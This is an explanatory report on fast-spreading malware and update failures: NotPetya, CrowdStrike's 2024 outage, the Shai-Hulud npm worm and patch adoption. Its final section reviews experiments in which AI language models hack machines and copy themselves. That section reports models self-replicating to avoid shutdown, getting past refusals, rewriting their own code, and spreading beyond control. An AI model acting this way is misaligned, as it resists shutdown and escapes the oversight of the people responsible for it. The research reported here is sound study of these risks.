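The journalist Andy Greenberg spent about nine months investigating NotPetya for his book *Sandworm*. One of the earliest victims he describes on Darknet Diaries is Oschadbank, a Ukrainian bank where the worm hit about 90% of the computers. The worm moved through the bank's network until it found an administrator's password, then spread to every machine the administrator could reach.

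Organizations across Ukraine shut down their networks to save them, but by then most of their machines were usually infected. The Health Ministry disconnected early in the day, which probably spared it serious damage. On his way home, Pavlo Bondarenko, one of its administrators, could not pay for the metro by card. He tried several cash machines before he found one that worked.

An infected computer restarted and displayed what looked like a routine disk repair while the worm encrypted its contents. It then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying was pointless, because the attackers had not designed the worm to keep track of the decryption keys. Analysts at ISSP, a Ukrainian security company, concluded within hours that the ransom demand was a cover for destruction. Two days after the attack, a senior Ukrainian police official also said it was probably a cover and that he suspected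 the attackers' real aim was to install other malicious software, according to Fortune's *Police suggest Petya ransomware attack was a distraction* (2017).

### Maersk's seven minutes

The attack on the Danish shipping group A.P. Moller-Maersk, which carried about a fifth of the world's trade, is one of the most fully documented on a company outside Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs it from public sources.

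A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the infected M.E.Doc update on 22 June. On 26 June an administrator logged in to that server, which let the worm steal the administrator's password. The attack began at about noon Ukrainian time the next day. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines in about an hour. By 1:21 p.m. the company's computer systems were down worldwide.

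These times are probably not exact. Idaho National Laboratory also reports that Microsoft recorded M.E.Doc launching the worm at around 1:30 p.m., nine minutes after Maersk had supposedly lost everything. The worm may have started at different times in different companies, or a clock may have been wrong. Even an error of an hour would be small compared with the time Maersk needed to recover.

Cranes and gates malfunctioned at 17 of Maersk's port terminals. Maersk's terminals at the Port of New York and New Jersey lost their computers, phones and gate system, and the staff switched to paper. Maersk and a local security company took three days to work out how NotPetya functioned. By 10 July, 13 days after the attack, Maersk had restored its global applications and some business functions, but the rest took several weeks.

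According to Idaho National Laboratory, Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, and the attack cost the company $350 million, including $30 million for recovery. Crosignani and colleagues put the cost at $300 million and write that Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days. Reinstalling is more plausible than replacing for most of the machines, since NotPetya destroyed data, not hardware.

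Whichever figure is right, Maersk took at least 2,000 times as long to restore its main systems as the worm took to spread through them. NotPetya only had to copy the same program onto machines that were already switched on and connected, while Maersk's staff had to rebuild thousands of machines and applications that did different jobs and depended on one another.

The company did keep working during the recovery. Its shipping volume fell by only 20%, because employees handled the rest by hand.

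### Checking the $10 billion

Most accounts put NotPetya's total damage at about $10 billion, usually without showing a calculation. The best independent check comes from Crosignani and colleagues, who studied how the losses passed from one company to another.

A search of company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit directly found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia with usable data. Together they lost about $1.8 billion. Merck, an American drug company, lost $670 million and could not fill orders for some vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million, mainly through its European subsidiary TNT Express, which was still doing some of its work by hand six weeks later. The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its computer systems were not fully integrated.

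The economists used a database of almost a million business relationships to identify these companies' customers, and compared the customers' profits with those of similar firms. They conservatively estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Many customers drew on cash reserves and bank credit, which allowed them to keep up investment and employment. Afterwards, the customers were more likely than other firms to find new suppliers and drop the ones that NotPetya had hit.

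The losses spread only one step along the supply chain, to the eight victims' direct customers. The economists found no significant effect on those customers' own customers or on the victims' suppliers.

Direct and downstream losses add up to $9.1 billion, close to the usual figure. The agreement is partly luck, because the study leaves out Ukraine, where about 75% of reported infections occurred, as well as governments, hospitals and private companies. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a rough allowance for these victims would raise the total to about $17 billion. But they also note that the study may overstate the loss to society, because rivals may have picked up some of the business and some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, a German skin-care company, said that €35 million of its sales had moved from the second quarter to the third.

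Halstead and Righetti also estimated the worldwide cost by a different method, which gave only $2.6 billion. They started from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya had cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, divided that amount by an estimated 500,000 infected computers in Ukraine, and scaled the cost per computer to incomes in other countries.

Neither figure behind this lower estimate is reliable. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such cost calculations "rather arbitrary". The figure of 500,000 computers comes from an anonymous security expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Another Ukrainian official said NotPetya had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. If the expert and this official were both right, Ukraine would have had only 5 million computers for more than 40 million people, which seems too few. The supply-chain study is better evidence, and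 it makes $10 billion a reasonable estimate, though the true figure could be a third of that or nearly twice as much.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer uses NotPetya and four other Russian operations to argue that hacking gives states less power than many people expect. Hackers have to find weaknesses in systems that others designed and exploit them without the owner noticing. He argues that this forces them to trade off speed, intensity and control.

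Speed here means the time from starting an operation to producing its effects. Intensity means how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it hits. Control means control over the hacked systems and what happens as a result. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study a target, so they make more mistakes. If they attack more machines, somebody is more likely to discover them, and the program is more likely to reach places they did not intend. Keeping tight control takes time and usually means hitting fewer targets.

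Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximize at most two of speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet's makers achieved a severe effect with a good deal of control, but needed about five years. He found similar trade-offs in five operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
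| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours | Staff restored power manually |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | A mistake stopped the program from damaging equipment |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers hit in Ukraine alone | Spread much further than intended |
| Bad Rabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Limited spread and reversible encryption |

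Maschmeyer judges that NotPetya was the only one of the five with a measurable effect on the balance of power, based on the same claim about Ukraine's GDP. He thinks the attackers lost control of it because they prepared it quickly and made it spread widely. Researchers at the security company ESET concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread. It damaged Russian companies too, including the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. The United States later imposed sanctions on Russia and charged six GRU officers.

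In an article for the Modern War Institute, Maschmeyer distinguishes an operation's impact from its value to the attacker. NotPetya had a large impact, but the sanctions reduced its value.

In the trilemma, Maschmeyer measures speed by how long an operation takes to prepare, which was months for NotPetya. The seven minutes it took to spread through Maersk are therefore not evidence against his argument.

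### Work done in advance

NotPetya is weak evidence that speed reduces control, because much of the work was done before the six months began. Sandworm adapted existing ransomware, took the password tool from a public project, and got EternalBlue from the leak. The group also had a working worm in December 2016, so it must have started earlier.

The comparison with Bad Rabbit has a similar problem. Maschmeyer attributes that program's longer preparation to the attackers' efforts to control it. But by his dates, they started on Bad Rabbit around September 2016, before they started on NotPetya, and the two programs shared most of their code. The twelve months spent on Bad Rabbit therefore include all six months spent on NotPetya, and nobody outside the group knows how much of the twelve months went into better control.

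If preparation can happen so far ahead, states can also stockpile exploits and secret access in peacetime and use them quickly in a crisis. Jason Healey of Columbia University, a former White House cyber official, gives two examples in his reply to Maschmeyer, *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). The United States had a plan, Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defenses on the morning of a larger attack. Russian spies who broke into thousands of organizations through SolarWinds, an American software company, could have restarted all the infected systems at a time Moscow chose.

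In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) answers that nobody knows whether Nitro Zeus would have worked, because the United States never tried it. He also stresses that hidden access is useful only until the victim finds it. EternalBlue supports both sides, since the NSA used it for years but then thieves stole it.

A stockpile can therefore shorten the time between deciding to attack and attacking, though its owner can't be sure that everything in it will still work. It does not reduce the total preparation, and having an exploit ready does not help an attacker predict where a worm will spread.

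### Scale and control

Healey accepts that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, but doubts that this is peculiar to hacking. He writes that bomber commanders in the Second World War had to balance the same three, and he would add secrecy as a fourth variable. Maschmeyer replies that secrecy is a condition for the whole operation, because a hacker who loses it usually loses access as well, whereas a bomb is just as destructive when the victim knows it is coming. NotPetya fits Maschmeyer's view of secrecy, since a company that had known about the infected update could have escaped by disconnecting one server.

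Healey is more persuasive about scale. He argues that Maschmeyer underrates single operations that reach many victims. The SolarWinds hackers gained access to 18,000 organizations and exploited just over a hundred of them. Maschmeyer sets this case aside because the hackers were collecting information rather than causing damage, and he insists that greater scale brings a greater risk of losing control. But SolarWinds shows that attackers can get into thousands of networks and still choose their victims.

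The M.E.Doc update that delivered NotPetya went to companies that did business in Ukraine, which gave the attackers many targets and a fair amount of control over who they were. They lost that control once the program began copying itself between computers, because the victims' network connections then determined where it spread.

Some analysts doubt that the harm abroad was an accident. Maschmeyer quotes one interpretation, that Russia wanted to warn foreign companies against doing business in Ukraine. The damage to Russian firms is the best evidence against this, because the GRU had no obvious reason to attack Rosneft. It is not conclusive, since the attackers may have foreseen such losses and accepted them. It was well known that multinational companies had offices in Kyiv. But even if the attackers were indifferent to the harm abroad, they could not direct the worm's spread or recall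 it after its release.

NotPetya therefore supports the trade-off between scale and control much better than the one between speed and control. Even for scale, the evidence applies more to worms than to hacking in general. All five of Maschmeyer's cases are Russian operations against Ukraine, and he attributes four of them to Sandworm. Ciaran Martin, who led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre until 2020, agrees in *Cyber, MacGyver, and the Limits of Covert Power* (2024) that NotPetya caused its worldwide damage by mistake. He notes that critics of this argument say the most effective operations may still be secret, or that other states might combine hacking with military force better than Russia has, but he says nobody can prove either claim.

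Healey wrote in 2013 that the effects of cyberattacks had so far been either widespread but brief, or lasting but narrow. NotPetya came closer than any earlier worm to being both widespread and lasting. It hit victims in 65 countries, and the largest spent weeks rebuilding their systems. But it did not achieve Russia's goal of stopping Ukraine's move toward the European Union. Ukraine's association agreement with the EU took full effect on 1 September 2017, nine weeks after the attack.

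## Trusted software channels: the CrowdStrike update, 2024, and the Shai-Hulud worm, 2025

NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software. The attackers first had to break into the software's supplier, but a supplier that sends out updates already has access to its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, far more than WannaCry had encrypted, although it withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

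### One field too many

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the part that runs on each customer's machine, works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates the sensor program only occasionally, but it also sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack to look for. Its senior vice president Adam Meyers testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that it was releasing 10 to 12 of these files a day.

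CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version from February 2024 that introduced a type of attack description with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four descriptions of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. A description sent out on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

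CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected. The file therefore took at most 78 minutes to spread, and many machines may have received it much sooner.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many large organizations use Falcon. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and some emergency call systems failed. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses, about half the usual figure for NotPetya.

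### Why everyone got it at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor program in stages, first to its own computers, then to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

None of this applied to the daily files. Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike had sent them "to all customers in one session" because it regarded them as configuration data, not code. A cautious customer who stayed two versions behind on the program still received the files at the same time as everyone else. Speed mattered because a description of a new attack protects customers only after it reaches them.

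### What staged release would have changed

In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines and watches for trouble before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released the daily files this way, and it now does. Each file goes to the company's own machines first. Customers can then take it early, wait for general release, delay it further or refuse it. They can also set separate schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical machines, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*.

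Releasing the update in stages would almost certainly have prevented the outage, because the fault appeared quickly on ordinary computers and CrowdStrike's own computers would have crashed first. Even if the first group had been 1% of the affected customers' machines, and CrowdStrike had needed the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The precaution was well known. Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had started releasing updates gradually after one of its updates crashed customers' computers in 2007.

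But staging catches only the faults that show up during the stages. The mismatch between 20 and 21 had already passed through CrowdStrike's staged release of the sensor program in February, when nothing yet used the last field. *Software is infrastructure* describes a similar failure at Google Cloud in mid-2025. Google had introduced new code region by region without problems, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. When that change came, services failed around the world. Google had prepared an emergency procedure for reversing the update, and recovery began in less than an hour.

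### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike had no such way to restore machines that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in Windows startup, so an affected computer could crash again before it received the corrected file. At first, somebody had to repair each machine in person. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi said that in rural areas it could take days for the right technician to arrive, and Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

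On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method, which Meyers credited with most of the recovery. By 29 July about 99% of sensors were back online. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete after ten days.

The best independent measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals on 19 July 2024. The data came from scans of hospitals' internet services that the team was already running to detect ransomware attacks. Of the outages timed with the main scans, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days. The failed services included fetal monitoring and access to patients' medical images. The scans covered only systems reachable from the internet, so a hospital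 could appear to have recovered while many of its desktop computers were still down.

### A worm in a package store

CrowdStrike alone controlled the channel that carried its update. The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025 and is named after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, spread through npm, a public store of JavaScript packages that thousands of people can publish to. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that developers build into their own programs. When a developer publishes a new version of a package, all of its users can get it immediately, and many of them fetch new versions automatically.

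According to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), the attackers usually began by taking over the account of someone who maintained a popular package, which they used to publish an infected version of the package. When another developer installed that version, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys, and used any that worked to publish infected versions of that developer's packages too. Like NotPetya, it could use stolen credentials to spread to fully patched machines.

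The first wave infected about 180 packages, according to Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* (2025). All About Industries' *Shai Hulud 2 New Worm Variant Compromises Thousands of NPM Packages* reports that a new version appeared between 21 and 24 November, without some of the weaknesses that had slowed the first. The news site CyberScoop reported that this version infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours.

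Several more waves followed in 2026. On 11 May, 84 infected files appeared across 42 packages within six minutes, and 169 npm packages were infected by the end of the day, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 19 May, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

Those bursts make the worm look faster than it was. Each came from a single hijacked account or publishing system, so it shows how quickly one attacker can publish with a script. The growth from 42 packages to 169 is a better measure of the worm's own spread. That is two doublings in less than a day, whereas Code Red doubled in well under an hour. Shai-Hulud could spread only when a package publisher, or a system working for one, installed an infected package.

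The package counts also don't measure how many computers the worm infected. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported on a variant that struck in August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count of at least 868 packages, in 1,381 infected versions. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly total. The share that were infected versions is unknown and probably small, since many projects keep using an older version until somebody changes it.

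### An outbreak that keeps returning

npm's operators can remove an infected version from the store for everybody at once, which is a great advantage over defenders who have to clean machines one by one. Developers then have to return to a safe version and replace every credential the worm might have stolen. npm also set a deadline of 9 December 2025 for revoking an older type of access key.

These measures ended individual waves but not the outbreak. On 12 May 2026 somebody published the worm's source code. On 1 June attackers used a program derived from it to infect at least 32 packages belonging to Red Hat, a business software company. The gap was 20 days, compared with 28 days between the EternalBlue leak and WannaCry. Unit 42 could not tell whether the original group was responsible for the June attack. If it was, it already had the code, and the 20 days are little evidence of how quickly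 attackers can put published code to use.

In September 2026, researchers found four infected releases that had passed npm's malware scanning, although the payload was already known (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). In October, the official Tensorlake package carried the worm (Antipov, 2026, *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*). In November, a descendant appeared in the equivalent store for Ruby, another programming language. Pandya (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials*, warns that it can delete a victim's files when somebody revokes a stolen access key, which is the obvious first step in the cleanup.

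Some companies also reinfected themselves because they used their own packages internally and installed the infected version again when they rebuilt a computer. IntelFusions reports that the incident response firm Sygnia advises victims to rebuild their publishing systems from trusted sources as well as delete the bad package. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) fairly describes the situation 13 months after the first wave.

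### How fast patches arrive

Patches travel over the same networks as worms and faulty updates, but they usually take far longer to reach most machines. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe their adoption with a simple curve. The share of machines patched after t days is

1 − e^(−t/144)

On this curve, the patch reaches half of all machines after 100 days and 90% after about 330. Only a third of computers would have had it when WannaCry struck on day 59, and just under three-quarters when Slammer struck on day 185. Lohn and Jackson chose 144 to match a typical vulnerability and were more interested in the curve's shape than in precise figures. The curve approaches 100%, though they note that some systems may never be able to take a patch.

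Patch adoption varies widely between programs. Halstead and Righetti point out that in the data behind the curve, from 2008 to 2014, the time for half of users to patch ranged from 15 to 268 days. They also found faster recent cases. In 2021, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers, owners patched 80% of the servers within 10 days and more than 92% within 23. One Microsoft document suggests that 90% of Windows 10 patches are in place after a week, and another gives 80% to 90% after a month. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that widely used software now reaches 90% adoption in two weeks to three months, but they lack good current data.

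Much of the improvement probably comes from automatic updating, which Microsoft promoted heavily with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free security upgrade released in August 2004. Some accounts credit the switch to updating by default with raising the share of up-to-date XP users from 5% to 90%. That figure is hard to trace to a measurement, and counts from the time show a slower rise. Microsoft had distributed 106 million copies after two months, enough for about 40% of XP computers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (2004). Bekker's *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (2005) put the total after nearly a year at 218 million, or 59% of an installed base that had grown to 371 million. These counts cover only one large upgrade. People who had installed it may well have kept up with the smaller patches that followed, so the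 90% could still be right for them.

Companies were much slower to upgrade. Months after the release, only 24% of the XP computers in a study of businesses had the upgrade, according to eWeek's *Push Is Coming to Shove for XP SP2 Deployment*. After customers complained that they needed time to prepare, Microsoft had suspended automatic delivery for eight months.

### Why owners wait

The businesses that put off Service Pack 2 had a good reason because, as Directions on Microsoft (2004) warned, it was incompatible with many applications. Smaller patches can cause trouble too. An interviewee in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) described a Windows patch that stopped newer desktop computers from printing through older servers. The interviewees wanted more automation but also more control over it.

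Testing a patch takes staff time, and installing it often means restarting a machine that people are using. *Software Security Patch Management* (2020), a review of the research, recommends weighing the security risk against both and looking for ways to avoid restarts. An organization with hundreds of applications has to do this constantly. After Slammer had strengthened the case for patching quickly, the CrowdStrike outage gave organizations another reason to wait.

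Even an owner with complete control of its machines can be slow to update them. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a large data center operator that updated the built-in software of its own network cards. On the regular maintenance schedule, the update took more than 60 days to reach 90% of machines and more than 120 to reach the last few. A special scheduling tool cut the rollout to under four weeks, mainly by reaching the 5% to 10% of machines that routine maintenance kept missing because neighboring ones were under repair.

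Other machines go unpatched because nobody is looking after them. Many of the Conficker infections that survived for almost six years were probably on such machines. Better testing or faster downloads would not have helped, because no one was there to start the installation.

### Who has to act

| Update | Who decided when to install it | Time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike file, 2024 | The supplier | 78 minutes at most | 8.5 million machines |
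| Windows 10 patches | Mostly the supplier, by default | 1 week to 1 month | 80% to 90% |
| Exchange patches during attacks, 2021 | Each owner | 10 days | 80% |
| Data center network cards | One owner | Over 60 days, later under 4 weeks | 90% |
| Typical patch, 2008 to 2014 | Mostly each owner | About 100 days | 50% |

These cases differ in many ways besides who made the decision, but two of CrowdStrike's own updates allow a cleaner comparison. The sensor version with the hidden flaw became available on 28 February, and customers could decide when to install it. The file that exposed the flaw reached the same computers, over the same connections, in 78 minutes or less. The difference came from CrowdStrike's rules for the two kinds of update, which it has since changed without needing a new way to send data.

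Control over a channel therefore determines the shortest possible deployment lag, but the actual lag also depends on how much disruption the people in charge will risk. The data center operator could have updated its machines sooner by interrupting more of its services.

CrowdStrike's customers now have to decide for themselves whether to delay the daily files. Delaying makes them safer from another faulty update, but they wait longer for protection against a new attack. At the hearing, Meyers told Representative Troy Carter that CrowdStrike could not override a customer's delay, even if the threat was serious.

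## Worms driven by AI models, 2024 to 2026

Every worm from Morris's to Shai-Hulud carried a set of attacks fixed before its release. Once computer owners blocked those attacks, the worm could spread no further. Since 2024, researchers have been building programs that use a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to choose an attack for each machine they reach. Some of these programs have spread through laboratory networks on their own, though far more slowly than Slammer or WannaCry.

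### A different attack for each machine

A worm can call a language model that runs on somebody else's servers, or it can carry its own. Calling a model is simpler, but the company that runs it can detect and refuse the worm's requests. A worm that carries its model needs the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Developers of "open-weight" models publish these for anyone to download, so no company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

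WannaCry broke into computers through one flaw, and the patch for that flaw stopped it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a worm with a language model would not depend on any single flaw, so one patch would close only one of its routes. The worm could examine a machine, guess at a weakness, try an attack, and try another if it failed. It might get into one computer through an old flaw, into the next through a badly configured website, and into a third with a password it had found on the second.

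The Morris worm and NotPetya also combined several ways of spreading, but their programmers had to write each one in advance. A worm with a language model could use flaws that became public after its release, if it could look up the details. Many computer owners take weeks or months to install a patch, so the worm would have some time to use a newly announced flaw.

### From copying to breaking in

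The earliest experiments tested only whether a model could copy itself. According to the blog summary *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that one open-weight model from Meta and one from Alibaba had done so. In a later study, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves when prompted, for example, to stop anyone from killing them. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) succeeded. One with 32 billion succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the machine it copied itself to.

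In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research required models to break into a computer before replicating. The target computer hosted a single website with one easy flaw and no defenses. The model had to find and exploit the flaw, obtain a login, copy a complete language model to the target and get it running there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

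| Model | Released | Success rate without refusals | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | open-weight | 33% | 27% |

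Air and colleagues publish the rates in the third column, which exclude every run in which the model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. The published rates are the better measure of ability because an attacker can ask again after a refusal. Guan and colleagues also note that people who run a model on their own hardware can get around its refusals.

Developers keep the weights of the Claude and GPT models secret, so these models copied the larger Qwen model instead of themselves. Their results therefore measure how well they could copy another model. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

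The copies could also attack further machines. In the most realistic test, the team started the smaller Qwen model with one prompt on a rented computer in Canada. The model broke into a computer in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a computer in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth computer in India. Each target's website had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per new machine.

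That pace is close to a best case, because the team had put each copy's next target at a known address and every target had a processor powerful enough to run the model. In the more controlled tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, only about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps without a failed attempt, although a real worm could retry after a failure.

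### The Toronto prototype

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested a worm on a whole network and published the results in June 2026. They built the network to imitate a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices, and gave each machine at least one known weakness. One machine had the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, which Microsoft had patched nine years earlier.

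The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The team did not train the model further, but added software that recorded its findings and supplied it with relevant technical information. Machines without a GPU could also host a copy of the worm, which sent its queries to a machine that had one.

The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. Each run started with one copy of the worm on one machine and continued without human help. In an average run, the worm correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, though only in two runs.

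The 20.4 machines with copies make up 61.8% of the 33-machine network. The paper also states that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. It still took over most of the network because other copies returned to the same machine and tried something else. A conventional worm, by contrast, gains nothing by repeating an exploit on a patched machine.

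The team also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, it had a document with published exploit instructions. The result is good evidence that the worm could follow new instructions, but weaker evidence that it could have worked out an exploit from an announcement alone.

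Guan and colleagues call the worm self-sustaining because it can run its model on the machines it captures. Their main experiment did not test this, because they had only 30 GPUs for all the simulated networks and every copy of the worm used the team's shared pool. In a separate test with real GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The team had also written the tools that the worm used to install its copies, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

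The worm rewrote parts of its own code several times after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers therefore did not trust any safeguard it could reach, so they contained it with barriers outside the virtual machines. They told the Canadian government about their results and left important details out of the paper.

### Anthropic's warning about household devices

The Toronto and Palisade models needed GPUs that cost thousands of dollars. On 12 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might start spreading across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, within months. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested the parts of this process separately in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

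The researchers first checked whether the hardware was good enough. They bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model ran, but produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*).

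A second experiment used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm started on one and had to find the others, copy itself over and get a model running on each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. The only open-weight model to complete every step was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

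Small models still produced some impressive results. One with only 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for their later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Anthropic's estimate of "months away" is an extrapolation. Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small models had improved and calculated that these models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. But GLM-5.2 had succeeded only in a simplified test, so matching it would not establish that a small model could break into real devices.

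Anthropic also expects such a worm to be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If that number doubled every three days, the worm would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million, roughly the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet made up mostly of off-brand TV boxes. Even then, the infected devices together would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data center chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices.

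Anthropic considers the worm dangerous because nobody could switch it off. The operator of a data center can shut down a model running there, but two million infected TV boxes would belong to separate owners, most of whom would not notice the infection. Conficker survived for years on neglected computers for much the same reason. Internet providers would have the best chance of stopping the worm. Household devices seldom send each other files of several gigabytes, so providers could look for such transfers and quarantine the customers involved.

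### Prepared targets and absent defenders

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer pointed out that the target machines required no login, that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread.

All of these experiments used targets that were, to some degree, easier to attack than real networks. Palisade's websites had flaws that were easy to exploit, and every machine in the Toronto network had at least one weakness. Guan and colleagues chose those weaknesses from public lists of flaws and mistakes that real attackers exploit, so each machine was realistic on its own. But they acknowledge that a real network would mix a few weak machines with many well-protected ones.

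The share of machines that are vulnerable matters more for an AI-driven worm than it did for Slammer. Slammer could waste nearly all its packets because sending each one used almost no resources, while the Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its language model for each target. By the growth equation that fitted Code Red, a worm spreads ten times more slowly if a tenth as many of the machines it tries are vulnerable. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half its network. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, it might have needed seven weeks to reach half of the vulnerable machines.

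None of the experiments included anyone trying to stop the worm. The Toronto machines had no antivirus software or active monitoring, and every machine could connect directly to every other. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and it left many traces that ordinary monitoring tools could have detected. A criminal would try to hide it. The experiment therefore shows that the worm could break in and copy itself when nobody interfered, but not whether defenders could stop it.

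Kurtzer's remaining points, about the human launch, are a fair reply to anyone who takes the experiments as proof that AI systems are about to escape by themselves. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to copy itself from its tendency to try, and they measured only the ability. There is less evidence on the tendency. They cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under pressure from their assigned work, after the researchers had given them control of a computer cluster.

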